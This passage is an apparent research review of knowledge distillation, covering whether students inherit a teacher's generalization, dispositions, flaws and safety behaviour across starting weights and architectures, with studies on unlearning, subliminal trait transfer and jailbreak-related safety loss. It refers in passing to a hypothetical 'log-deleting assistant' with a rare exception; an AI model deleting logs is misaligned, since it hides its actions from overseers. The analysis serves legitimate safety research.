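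Copying the teacher's outputs made each student more like the teacher on ordinary text, but its later generalization stayed at the floor. When Yang and Park weighted the copying five times as heavily, the two weak students still scored only about 0.11 and 0.10. Copying the teacher's representation worked much better, but only when the students were still trained to match it during fine-tuning. When that training stopped before fine-tuning, one student's score rose to 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other's reached 0.10.

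This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a successor from a predecessor's answers, but the shifted test came after further training. Before that fine-tuning, all the networks were at chance on the angle task. The test therefore shows what the student was ready to learn, not how it would have answered an unfamiliar prompt straight after distillation. A successor that is trained further after distillation would face this problem. One could also object that a student with 84% agreement is a poor copy, and that a closer one might have inherited more.

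The second part of the study makes that objection less plausible. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions were each pretrained ten times with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about 400 invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They also trained the models to name the country for 240 of the people, and tested them on the other 160. Without distillation, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones.

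Copying a strong run's outputs brought next-token agreement to 92–96%, but test accuracy stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning. Copying its representation at a deep layer raised the weakest small model's accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403, while a control that pulled the same model towards its own earlier representation reached 0.256. In the larger models, copying from the two deepest layers tested beat the control in 22 of 24 settings and raised one student's accuracy from 0.278 to 0.47–0.56.

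However, the method is sensitive to the choice of layers and weights. Early layers transferred nothing useful, and Yang and Park settled on deep layers and light weights after their first attempt with the larger models failed to beat the control. They have good evidence that some of what makes a run generalize well is missing from its outputs on ordinary text, but their evidence about what is missing is weaker, since none of their summaries of a representation's geometry predicted which runs would do well.

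### Starting weights, data order and a labelling error

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied starting weights and data order separately in 270 small transformers that learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The first rule is that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second is that the brackets must also nest properly. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which satisfy the first rule but not the second.

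Every network classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, some networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly all of them. Li and colleagues found that data order and starting weights mattered about equally. Changing either one alone could shift a network's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

Yang and Park tested whether a good run owes its success to either its starting weights or its data order alone. They crossed the starting weights of ten networks with the data orders of the same ten and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A network's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) nor how its data order did with other starting weights (r = 0.02). The starting weights of the best network averaged a score of only 0.15 with the other orders. Each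 combination ran only once, so the results can't support fine distinctions, but they show no sign that some starting weights are good regardless of data order. In the weaker sense of "shared initialization", a student starts from its teacher's random weights. If it then sees different data in a different order, there is little reason to expect it to generalize as the teacher did.

Even fixing the complete seed may not make retrained models behave alike. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal rates of one-billion-parameter language models prompt by prompt in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The rates correlated at 0.98 within one pretraining run, at 0.81 between runs with different seeds, and at only 0.84 between runs with the same seed.

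A discovery from October 2026 complicates some of the earlier work on this question. *PolyPythias* (2025), the release that supplied Pythia's extra seeds, lists three 160-million-parameter "weight-seed" models as differing from the original Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues examined the saved files and found that the three models had their own random weights at step 0, but that by step 1 exact copies of Pythia-160M's starting weights had replaced them, apparently through a reset. Probably only a trace of the first step survived, in the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages to decide the size of each update.

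The three models therefore repeat Pythia-160M's training with the same starting weights and data order, but with a very small disturbance. By the end of training, though, their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of models that had seen the data in another order. The disturbance had grown into a large difference in weights, but the models' behaviour may not differ as much.

The error undermines any conclusion about the separate effect of starting weights that rests on these three models, because the comparison measured the effect of the disturbance instead. It also affects some conclusions about data order. The companion "data-seed" models share Pythia-160M's starting weights, as described, but their data orders differ from those of the fully reseeded models with the same seed numbers. Comparisons that assumed these data orders matched need to be redone.

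Other results are not affected. Yang and Park used the fully reseeded series, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that the first three models in that series have their own starting weights. Li and colleagues trained their own networks, and Tang and colleagues retrained two models with new starting weights for their comparisons.

### How much of the spread to believe

Some of the variation in scores between runs comes from which questions the test happens to include. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much variation would remain with unlimited test questions. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on one language task, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the actual test, but only 0.21 points after this correction. About 93% of the variance was therefore noise from the limited test set.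 For the larger version, the correction only reduced the standard deviation from 2.24 points to 2.08, so not every model trained in the same way is as stable as the smaller one.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar mixture in networks that classify photographs of skin conditions. Sampling noise could largely explain why accuracy varied between seeds on one skin type, but probably not on another.

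This correction supports the reply only when agreement means equal average rates. Two runs with the same true accuracy can get different scores on a test only if they answer some of its questions differently. Score differences that count as noise in the average therefore reflect real disagreement when one compares the runs answer by answer.

The seed also matters less when the architecture or the training method strongly favours one rule. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues trained some networks with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All 60 one-layer networks trained this way adopted the counting rule. Without the penalty, 18 of 30 judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, though they did not use this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have failed. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, all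 leaned towards the nesting rule. But three-layer transformers, which were no worse at the task, varied enormously.

Synthetic tasks probably exaggerate how often the seed matters. Li and colleagues designed their training data so that two rules fitted equally well, whereas a large body of natural text often contains a few examples that favour one rule. Li and colleagues also expect scale to reduce the influence of random variation without removing it. The Pythia models, which were trained on natural text before Yang and Park fine-tuned them, differed by a factor of less than two on the shifted test, compared with seven for the city networks. Even that may overstate the usual spread among the larger models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) notes that two of the reseeded 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss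 during training and ended with next-token probabilities far from those of the other runs.

The exaggeration matters for most requests to a deployed assistant, because the training data will have settled what to do, so experiments with deliberately ambiguous data are a bad guide. It matters less for a rare exception, like the log-deleting assistant's, because the ordinary requests are consistent with two sensible rules for handling it, just as the bracket strings were consistent with both counting and nesting.

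## Distillation experiments: does the student's starting point matter?

Yang and Park's students each started from their own pretrained weights, so they might have inherited more from the teacher with a better starting point. Stanton and colleagues had tested one alternative starting point in 2021, using image networks small enough to train many times.

### Starting from the teacher's random weights

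The networks were ResNet-20s, which have 20 layers, and the pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student had the same design, a setup called self-distillation, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. Some students started from new random weights, and others from the teacher's initial random weights.

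Over ten trials, students with new random weights agreed with the teacher on 77.2% of test pictures, and students that started from the teacher's initial weights agreed on 77.1%. The two groups' full output probabilities were also about equally far from the teacher's. Starting from the teacher's initial weights slightly raised CKA (centered kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally, but made no visible difference to the answers.

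These students disagreed with their teacher on nearly a quarter of the test pictures, even though those were of the same kind as the training pictures. They had not fully matched the teacher on the training pictures either. Agreement there was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. We therefore can't infer from the 77% agreement on test pictures how a student that fitted its training data perfectly would handle new inputs.

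### Loss basins

Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

θ_student = λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, training stalled and the student still disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, the training loss fell to its optimum and the student agreed with the teacher on nearly 100% of the training pictures.

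The sudden change makes sense if the loss has several basins. One can picture the loss as a landscape, in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the mismatch with the teacher. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it ends at the bottom of the basin it starts in, even if another basin is deeper. Suppose a network has one weight w, and the loss is

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.2(w − 1)²

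The teacher's weight is 1, where the loss is zero. The loss has a second low point of 0.76 at about w = −0.89, and a ridge between the two at about w = −0.11. If the random weight is −1, a mixture with λ = 0.25 starts at −0.5, on the wrong side of the ridge, and training moves it to −0.89. More training doesn't help this student, because every small step towards the teacher's weight increases the loss. A mixture with λ = 0.5 starts at 0, and training moves it to 1.

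A real network has too many weights to draw such a picture, but the researchers plotted the loss on the plane through the teacher's weights, the student's starting weights and its final weights. With λ at 0 or 0.25, the student ended up in a different basin from the teacher, and with λ at 0.375 it ended up in the same one. Starting from the teacher's initial random weights was evidently not enough to put a student in the teacher's basin. The teacher moved away from those weights as it trained, and a student that starts from them but trains on different targets can end up somewhere else.

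A student does not always need such help. On handwritten digits, a five-layer network trained on enough pictures reached over 99% agreement with a teacher of the same design. The teacher had learned from only 200 examples and got about 15% of test digits wrong, so the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes. We would expect this result if the reply is right, and it resembles Phuong and Lampert's theorem that a linear student recovers its teacher exactly from enough varied prompts.

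More data helped less on CIFAR-100. With a larger network, ResNet-56, adding synthetic pictures raised agreement between student and teacher on test pictures, but agreement stayed below 80%. On the enlarged training set, it fell to 95% because the student had more to match. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the students worse on every measure. Developers who add strange prompts to a transfer set to cover rare situations could face the same problem, although large language models may not behave like these networks.

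### How much of the agreement comes from the teacher?

A student may agree with its teacher just because both are right. To check this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on the outputs of an independent teacher and measured how often they agreed with the first teacher. Each teacher was an ensemble, a group of ResNet-56 networks whose probabilities are averaged. The best students agreed with their own teacher on about 86% of test pictures, and students of the independent teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much. This supports the reply in one respect, since similar networks trained on similar data agree on most ordinary inputs. But it also means that a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the student has learned anything specific to its teacher.

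Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) used a stricter comparison in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. In their self-distillation experiments, every student and a control network started from the teacher's initial weights. The control learned from the ordinary labels in a different order and never saw the teacher's outputs. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 categories, the distilled students agreed with the teacher on 84.9% of test pictures, compared with 84.7% for the control.

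The teacher in that experiment had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so its soft labels contained little information beyond the ordinary ones. The researchers then trained another teacher on randomly distorted pictures, which left it less certain about its training data. Agreement was 80.4% for the control and 86.4% for the distilled students. All of these networks shared a starting point, so the difference came from how much information the teacher's probabilities contained.

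The students mainly gained agreement with the teacher's mistakes. With the less certain teacher, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on pictures the teacher got wrong and by much less on those it got right. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the increases were up to 10 points on wrong predictions and just over 2 on right ones. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because two networks that are usually right already agree on most right answers and have less room to agree more.

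The training objective also contributes to it. The students learned from a blend of ordinary labels and teacher probabilities, with weight α on the teacher. If s_k and t_k are the probabilities that student and teacher give to a wrong answer k, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for k is

s_k − αt_k

Training therefore pushes s_k towards αt_k. Suppose the teacher assigns 60% probability to a wrong answer and 30% to the right one. With α = 0.9, the student's targets are 54% and 37%, so it learns the teacher's mistake. With α = 0.1, they are 6% and 93%, so it learns the right answer from the label.

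Mason-Williams and colleagues confirmed that a student can copy a specific mistake. They trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then counted how models completed "th" on clean text. The teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. Students wrote it 436 times on average with α = 0.9, but only 106 times with α = 0.1, the same as the control. So a student can learn a habit that its own training text contradicts, if the teacher's probabilities show the habit and are weighted heavily enough. The log-deleting assistant's exception is different because the prompts never elicit it, whereas "the" is one of the most common words in English.

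### Fidelity with less data and larger models

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only part of their teacher's training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students trained on ordinary labels classified 35% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for students trained on the teacher's soft labels. With all the data, the advantage shrank to 2 percentage points. Students never agreed with their teacher completely, but across datasets of different sizes, distillation improved accuracy most where it most increased agreement. This suggests that imitating the teacher improves accuracy when data are scarce.

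The same study found that soft labels can partly make up for different starting points. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, distilled students that started from different random weights were more alike internally than networks trained on ordinary labels. In language models, however, distillation often left students less like their teacher internally than ordinary training did.

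A developer who distilled the same teacher twice could get two rather different students. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, examined the usual method for language models, in which the student sees one sampled response to each prompt. They found that each student's answers varied less than the teacher's, but that substantial variation remained between students.

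With larger language models, students can often match their teachers' final answers even when their reasoning differs. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the outputs of larger models from the same families. Small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 89% of problems in one arithmetic test and 94.5% in another. Agreement fell as student size increased, perhaps because more capable students have more tendencies of their own.

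Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. Distillation increased the overlap, but students whose reasoning was closer to the teacher's did not score noticeably better. Word overlap is a crude measure because two texts can express the same steps in different words, though a second measure based on meaning gave nearly the same ranking. If student and teacher reach their answers by different steps, their agreement on school arithmetic is weak evidence that they will agree on problems where only one of the methods works.

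### Two students with the same outputs

An experiment on unlearning gives the clearest evidence that the starting point can matter even when the outputs match. Unlearning methods try to remove an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, from a trained model without training a new one. Often they only suppress the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning would still bring the ability back if the model had unlearned it perfectly, judging by its outputs.

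They trained a 100-million-parameter language model, the reference model, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone, to represent perfect removal of Korean. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text, one starting from the reference model and the other from random weights. Both students' measured divergence from the oracle fell towards zero.

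The researchers fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as an attacker trying to recover the ability would. The student that started from the reference model relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly started student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same for arithmetic with 300-million-parameter models, where the reference model had learned all four operations and the oracle only addition and subtraction.

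The gap in the prompts can't explain this difference, because the students had trained on Korean text and matched the oracle there too. Evidently, two models can give nearly the same outputs in the area of interest and still differ in what a little further training brings out. Similarly, Yang and Park found that copying a teacher's internal representation improved later generalization, but copying its outputs did not.

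Neither experiment shows that the models would have behaved differently before the further training. Models with an average divergence near zero could still differ in rare contexts, but Lee and colleagues did not look for such differences. Their result matters most for a successor that developers will later fine-tune. If the successor starts from a base model with behaviours that the teacher lacks, distillation may suppress those behaviours without removing them.

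In practice no oracle is available, so the researchers repeated the distillation with ordinary unlearned models as teachers, which had suppressed Korean or multiplication and division but could quickly relearn them. Randomly initialized students copied the teachers' visible behaviour but relearned the missing abilities much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the relevant data. The improvement was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. For example, one method left accuracy on multiplication and division at 6.8%, compared with 1.3% for a better method, and did more damage to addition and subtraction.

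So the randomly started students largely failed to inherit an ability that their teachers had but did not show. That is good if the ability is dangerous, but less welcome to a developer who hopes a new model will pick up the old one's dispositions for situations the prompts don't cover. The parallel is loose, since an ability that fine-tuning can revive differs from a disposition to act in a certain way, but in both cases the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

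### Adding some noise to the starting weights

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation. The student's starting weights were

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α (here unrelated to the weight on the teacher's probabilities) sets how much of the unlearned model the noise replaces. If α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher. If α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. In the main experiments β was 0.1, so a larger α mostly shrank the original weights and added a little noise. The student then trained on the teacher's outputs until it had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or had gone once through the pretraining data.

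The researchers tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Higher values damaged the student more, which made it slower to relearn the unwanted ability but meant that repairing it took more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 to do so. At its strongest, the method produced a student as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

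This procedure resembles the mixture of teacher and random weights in the 2021 study, but the Korean results changed gradually, while the CIFAR-100 results jumped. The two experiments measured different things. A student might end up in the teacher's basin and match its outputs at many levels of noise, but lose more of what those outputs don't reveal as the noise increases. If so, two models in the same basin don't necessarily share everything that further training could bring out.

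The method is less proven on larger models. In a pretrained two-billion-parameter model tested for hazardous knowledge, it again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5% on average. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

### Reconciling the two meanings of shared initialization

Sharing the teacher's random start made no difference to fidelity in the 2021 study, but the theorem on trait transmission depends on shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transmission requires them, because the student needs the same internal structure that turned the teacher's trait into a shift in its outputs. Tang and colleagues have since shown that transmission can occur without them, though it was much weaker in their Pythia models. Among runs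 that beat every control, the median transfer was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 6 when they shared only their random start, and 0.8 when they shared neither the random start nor the order of the training data.

These findings fit together if the main factor is how close the student starts to the teacher's final weights. This is an inference from several experiments, none of which tested it directly for behaviour in rare situations. When the teacher is a lightly fine-tuned copy of a base model, a student that starts from that base is already close to the teacher. When the two share only a random initialization and the teacher is then fully trained, they may be far apart when distillation begins. A shared random initialization can still be enough if the teacher has hardly moved from it, which is the case the theorem describes.

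A study of image generators supports this reading. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) used teachers that reproduced some of their training pictures, a fault called memorization. A student with the teacher's architecture picked up part of this fault, but memorization stayed near zero in students that started from random weights or had a different architecture. According to the paper, a student far from the teacher's solution cannot match it precisely, so it learns a smoother version that leaves out individual pictures. Such a student might lose a teacher's rare exceptions in the same way.

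Other results fit less well. In the OLMo models that Tang and colleagues tested, a shared random start gave no advantage over a different one. The inference predicts this but does not explain the smaller advantage in Pythia. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) started students from the trained weights of teachers that had learned to avoid misleading shortcuts. This narrowed the gap between teacher and student by only 1.2 points on average, compared with 4.5 for adding more varied data. But when the teacher was larger, the student received only the teacher's first few layers, so many of these students may not have started near the teacher in the relevant sense.

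Even if the inference is right, having weights close to the teacher's mainly preserves what the starting model already does. If the log-deleting assistant learned its exception in fine-tuning, a student that starts from the base model has weights close to the assistant's but lacks the exception. Only a student that starts from the fine-tuned assistant has the exception from the start, and a successor with a new architecture cannot start from that assistant's weights.

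## Distillation between different architectures: which habits carry over?

A student whose architecture differs from its teacher's has to learn the teacher's habits largely from the teacher's outputs. The clearest tests of whether this works on unfamiliar inputs use two architectures that handle such inputs very differently. A student that follows its teacher on those inputs will then behave noticeably differently from a model with the student's architecture trained without the teacher.

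### A convolutional teacher and a fully connected student

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, ran such a test with handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it responds to a digit in much the same way wherever the digit is. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so what it learns about a stroke in the middle doesn't carry over to the same stroke near the edge.

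The researchers trained both designs on ordinary digits and tested them on resized and shifted ones. Students learned only from a teacher's soft labels on the ordinary digits. The table gives average accuracy over four runs.

| Network | Trained on | Ordinary digits | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | correct labels | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected | outputs of a fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
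| Fully connected | outputs of a convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional | correct labels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional | outputs of a fully connected teacher | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

On resized digits, training the student on the convolutional teacher's outputs closed about two thirds of the gap between the designs. Using a fully connected teacher closed about a quarter of it, so soft labels help somewhat whatever the teacher's design. On shifted digits, the convolutional teacher's outputs closed 23% of the gap and the fully connected teacher's only 4%. The student was never trained on resized or shifted digits, so the convolutional teacher's outputs on ordinary digits must have carried part of a bias that the student's own design lacks.

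The linear theory suggests why shifting was harder. The training digits are centered in the image, and the pixels near the edge are almost always black. Those pixels are like the feature that was zero in every prompt, because matching the teacher on ordinary digits does not determine the weights attached to them.

When the teacher had the wrong bias, the student mostly did not inherit it. A convolutional student of a fully connected teacher still classified 97.6% of shifted digits correctly, although such teachers average only 37.3%. This helps if the aim is accuracy, but it means the student did not copy its teacher faithfully. On ordinary digits, the two models' error rates add up to 2.5%, so they agreed on at least 97.5% of them. On at least 60% of shifted digits, the student was right and the teacher was wrong. A fully connected student of a convolutional teacher did worse than its teacher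 on shifted digits, and the two disagreed on at least 47% of them. In both cases, the models agreed almost perfectly on ordinary digits, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

### A recurrent teacher and a transformer student

The same study included a language task in which the network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. Nouns between the subject and verb can cause errors, as "bottles" might in "the label on the bottles is". LSTMs, which must compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, did better than transformers, which can access every earlier word directly. The LSTMs scored 92.8% and the transformers 71.7%, averaged over sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns.

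Abnar and colleagues also built two transformers that were more like LSTMs. One could only look back at earlier words, and the other also applied the same layer repeatedly. All three kinds of transformer improved when they learned from an LSTM's outputs, but those designed more like the teacher closed more of the gap with it.

| Transformer student | Overall accuracy, trained on labels | Overall accuracy, LSTM teacher | Share of the gap to the LSTM closed |
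|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.4% | 96.0% | 24% |
| Looks back only | 96.4% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Looks back only, repeats one layer | 96.9% | 97.5% | 73% |

This supports a moderate version of the reply, in which similarity comes in degrees and more of it helps. But the differences are small, and each average comes from only four runs.

Learning from an LSTM teacher also improved transformer students' calibration, narrowing the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Soft labels alone can improve calibration, but transformers that learned from other transformers showed no significant gain, so the LSTM's bias probably contributed. In the digit experiment, a convolutional teacher improved the fully connected student's calibration on all three test sets, including the two unfamiliar ones.

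The study also compared the models' mistakes sentence by sentence. A standard transformer that had learned from an LSTM shared more errors with that LSTM than with a transformer trained on labels. So the student had picked up some of the teacher's particular mistakes as well as its average accuracy. However, the test sentences were of the same kind as the training sentences.

When LSTMs instead learned from a transformer's outputs, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.8%, still above the 95.4% of transformers trained on labels. As with the digits, the student's architecture limited how much of a worse teacher's behaviour it took on.

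### Invariances, preferences and shared weaknesses

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines which of a teacher's less obvious properties pass to its students. Most of the experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained students on both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs. The paper also tests copying the teacher's internal features, but the results below come from copying outputs.

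In one experiment, a student partly inherited its teacher's indifference to colour changes. The teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with randomly altered colours, gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time. A smaller network of the same family, ResNet-18, did so 71.3% of the time when it learned from labels on unaltered photographs, and 82.1% when it learned from the ResNet-50, still without seeing any altered photographs. With a ResNet-50 that had not trained on altered colours as its teacher, the student reached only 74.0%, so about 8 of the 11 points gained came from the first teacher's colour training. Artificial soft labels, made by adding noise to the correct ones, also helped only slightly.

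Students can inherit weaknesses too. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher's weights to find small changes to photographs that would make it misclassify them. The teacher was a VGG-19 and the students were ResNet-18s, which have a different convolutional design. Photographs that fooled the teacher also fooled a student trained on labels 36.2% of the time and a student distilled from the teacher 43.0% of the time. To check whether distillation makes networks easier to fool in general, they repeated the test with photographs designed to fool an unrelated network. These fooled distilled students 70.5% of the time and other students 69.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. The distilled students had therefore inherited something specific to their teacher.

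A third property was whether a network classifies images by shape or texture, which can be tested with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in random styles, chose the shape in 81% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. The student, a ResNet-18, normally does so 21% of the time. Learning from this teacher raised the figure to 26% when the teacher's outputs had a low weight in training and to 50% when they had a high weight. But the high weight also reduced the student's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%. The student had become more like the teacher in general, copying its poor accuracy as well as its preference for shape.

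Transformers were much less effective teachers for convolutional students in all three tests. The photographs that fooled a transformer teacher fooled its ResNet-18 student no more often than they fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 (21.6% against 21.9%). The student's shape preference did not change either, although the transformer favoured shape 61.5% of the time. The shape comparison with the ResNet-50 teacher is not quite fair, because the repainted photographs had given that teacher an unusually strong preference. On a stronger colour test, a transformer teacher raised the student's consistency from 60.8% to 62.5%, while the colour-trained ResNet-50 raised it to 75.3%.

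*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar transfer into a wider range of convolutional designs. Its distillation method made every design tested rely more on shape. Resistance to small adversarial changes improved less consistently, in 19 of 30 settings. Convolutional designs are evidently similar enough for one method to work on many of them, but we can't tell from these results how well it would work on a transformer.

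Ojha and colleagues also measured how often teacher and student gave the same answer, right or wrong, on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. With a VGG-19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, distillation raised agreement from 33.6% to 37.6% on sketches, from 21.7% to 28.8% on pictures repainted in other styles, and from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary photographs. Agreement rose more on the unfamiliar pictures, where there was more room to improve, but the two models still disagreed on most of them.

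Another experiment is the most encouraging for the reply, though its teacher and student had the same architecture. The teacher learned to read digits on plain, coloured and photographic backgrounds. The student saw the teacher's outputs for plain digits only, yet it scored 91.8% on coloured backgrounds, compared with 72.9% for a network trained on plain digits with ordinary labels. On photographic backgrounds, the scores were 67.9% and 56.1%. Ojha and colleagues suggest that soft labels indicate how far each example lies from the boundaries between the teacher's answers. Enough of these distances can determine the boundaries even where the student has no examples, as in Phuong and Lampert's theorem for linear models.

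### Converting transformers into other designs

Researchers now regularly turn one kind of language model into another. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, which becomes expensive for long texts. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a summary of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, the summary is a table of numbers S, and each new token changes it by

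S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

where v_t is the information to store and k_t is a key for finding it later. The table never grows, so later entries can interfere with earlier ones.

These conversions are an imperfect test for a successor with a new design, because they do not rely on outputs alone. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small Qwen3 model and copied the rest of the network from the teacher. They trained the new layers to reproduce the old layers' internal results before training the whole student on the teacher's probabilities. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that such methods keep most of the teacher's parameters. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) converted transformers into a state-space design called Mamba, and found that students that did not start from the transformer's weights were significantly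 worse at predicting text. So a successor whose design differs only in some layers can still start from many of its teacher's weights.

The copied weights also explain how conversion can use so little data. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, needed 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the original models' training data. A sample that small will contain few of the rare situations that shaped the teacher. If the student handles them as the teacher did, it is probably because the copied weights still produce that behaviour with the new layers in place.

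The main results in this literature are benchmark scores, which measure average performance rather than how often the student and teacher give the same answer. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) aimed for "lossless" distillation, which they judged by the share of benchmarks on which the student matches or beats its teacher within a set tolerance. By that standard, a student that improves on its teacher still counts as lossless, and some of their students did earn higher ratings than their teachers for responses to instructions. They also found that training only on the teacher's probabilities gave worse results than a mixture that put most of the weight on the actual next token. Such a mixture makes sense for building a capable model, but not for preserving a particular teacher's dispositions.

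Benchmark scores can miss a large difference between student and teacher. Kostelec and colleagues retested a converted model with seven billion parameters. Its developers had scored it by checking which of several given answers it assigned the highest probability. Under that method, it trailed its teacher by an average of only 0.2 percentage points on four benchmarks. When both models had to write out their answers, the gap was 20.8 points. On a test of school mathematics, the teacher scored 90.2% and the student 17.4%.

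A likely reason is that a model writing an answer has to continue from its own earlier words. Once the student writes something the teacher would not have written, its training may not have covered the resulting context, and it can make further errors. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) makes a related point about long chains of reasoning, where the model's earlier text matters more and more as the chain grows.

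Long inputs test off-distribution behaviour more directly. Kostelec and colleagues trained their own student on texts of about 4,000 tokens. It kept 86–90% of its teacher's accuracy on knowledge tests, but only 58% on a set of long-input tasks.

Conversion can lose a specific behaviour. In a small experiment, Bao (2026, *Stuck on "A"*) converted another small Qwen3 model, again replacing 21 of 28 attention layers. After end-to-end distillation, the student predicted ordinary text almost as well as its teacher, with an average divergence of 0.16 per token. But on a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, the student scored 28.8% and the teacher 50.6%, where guessing gives 25%.

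Bao then asked the student 161 other questions four times each, moving the answers to different letters. It chose "A" 81% of the time, and for 106 questions it gave the same letter all four times, so it was often choosing by letter rather than by answer. According to Bao, this is because ordinary text contains hardly any multiple-choice questions, so matching the teacher on it provides almost no training in the format. Another 1,000 training steps, mostly on such questions, raised the exam score to 41.3%.

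Safety behaviour has received less attention. Bao writes that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but trained the persona into the model after converting it, so the student did not inherit the persona from the teacher. Bao also found that the final model's refusals were unstable when it sampled its responses.

Two studies outside the conversion literature looked at safety directly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) distilled safe responses to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, then tested the students on separate prompts that included two further languages, Swahili and Javanese. The distillation made the students less safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that an alignment gap remained between teachers and students, and that some larger and more capable teachers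 were worse at aligning certain students. Neither study isolates the effect of architecture, but both are reasons not to assume that safe behaviour carries over as readily as a preference for shape.

### Common habits and rare exceptions

These experiments show that a student can take on part of a bias that its own architecture lacks, so the two models don't strictly need to be similar. A successor with a new architecture may therefore inherit some of its predecessor's general habits and apply them to inputs that neither model's developers thought to include.

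But the properties that transferred affect the teacher's outputs on a great many ordinary inputs. A network that recognizes digits by their shape will give somewhat different probabilities for almost every digit than one that relies on particular pixels. A preference for shape over texture has the same kind of influence on photographs of cats, cars and chairs. Each example gives the student a little evidence about the habit, and thousands of them add up. (Traits that pass through apparently unrelated data may seem to be an exception, but there teacher and student usually start from the same weights.)

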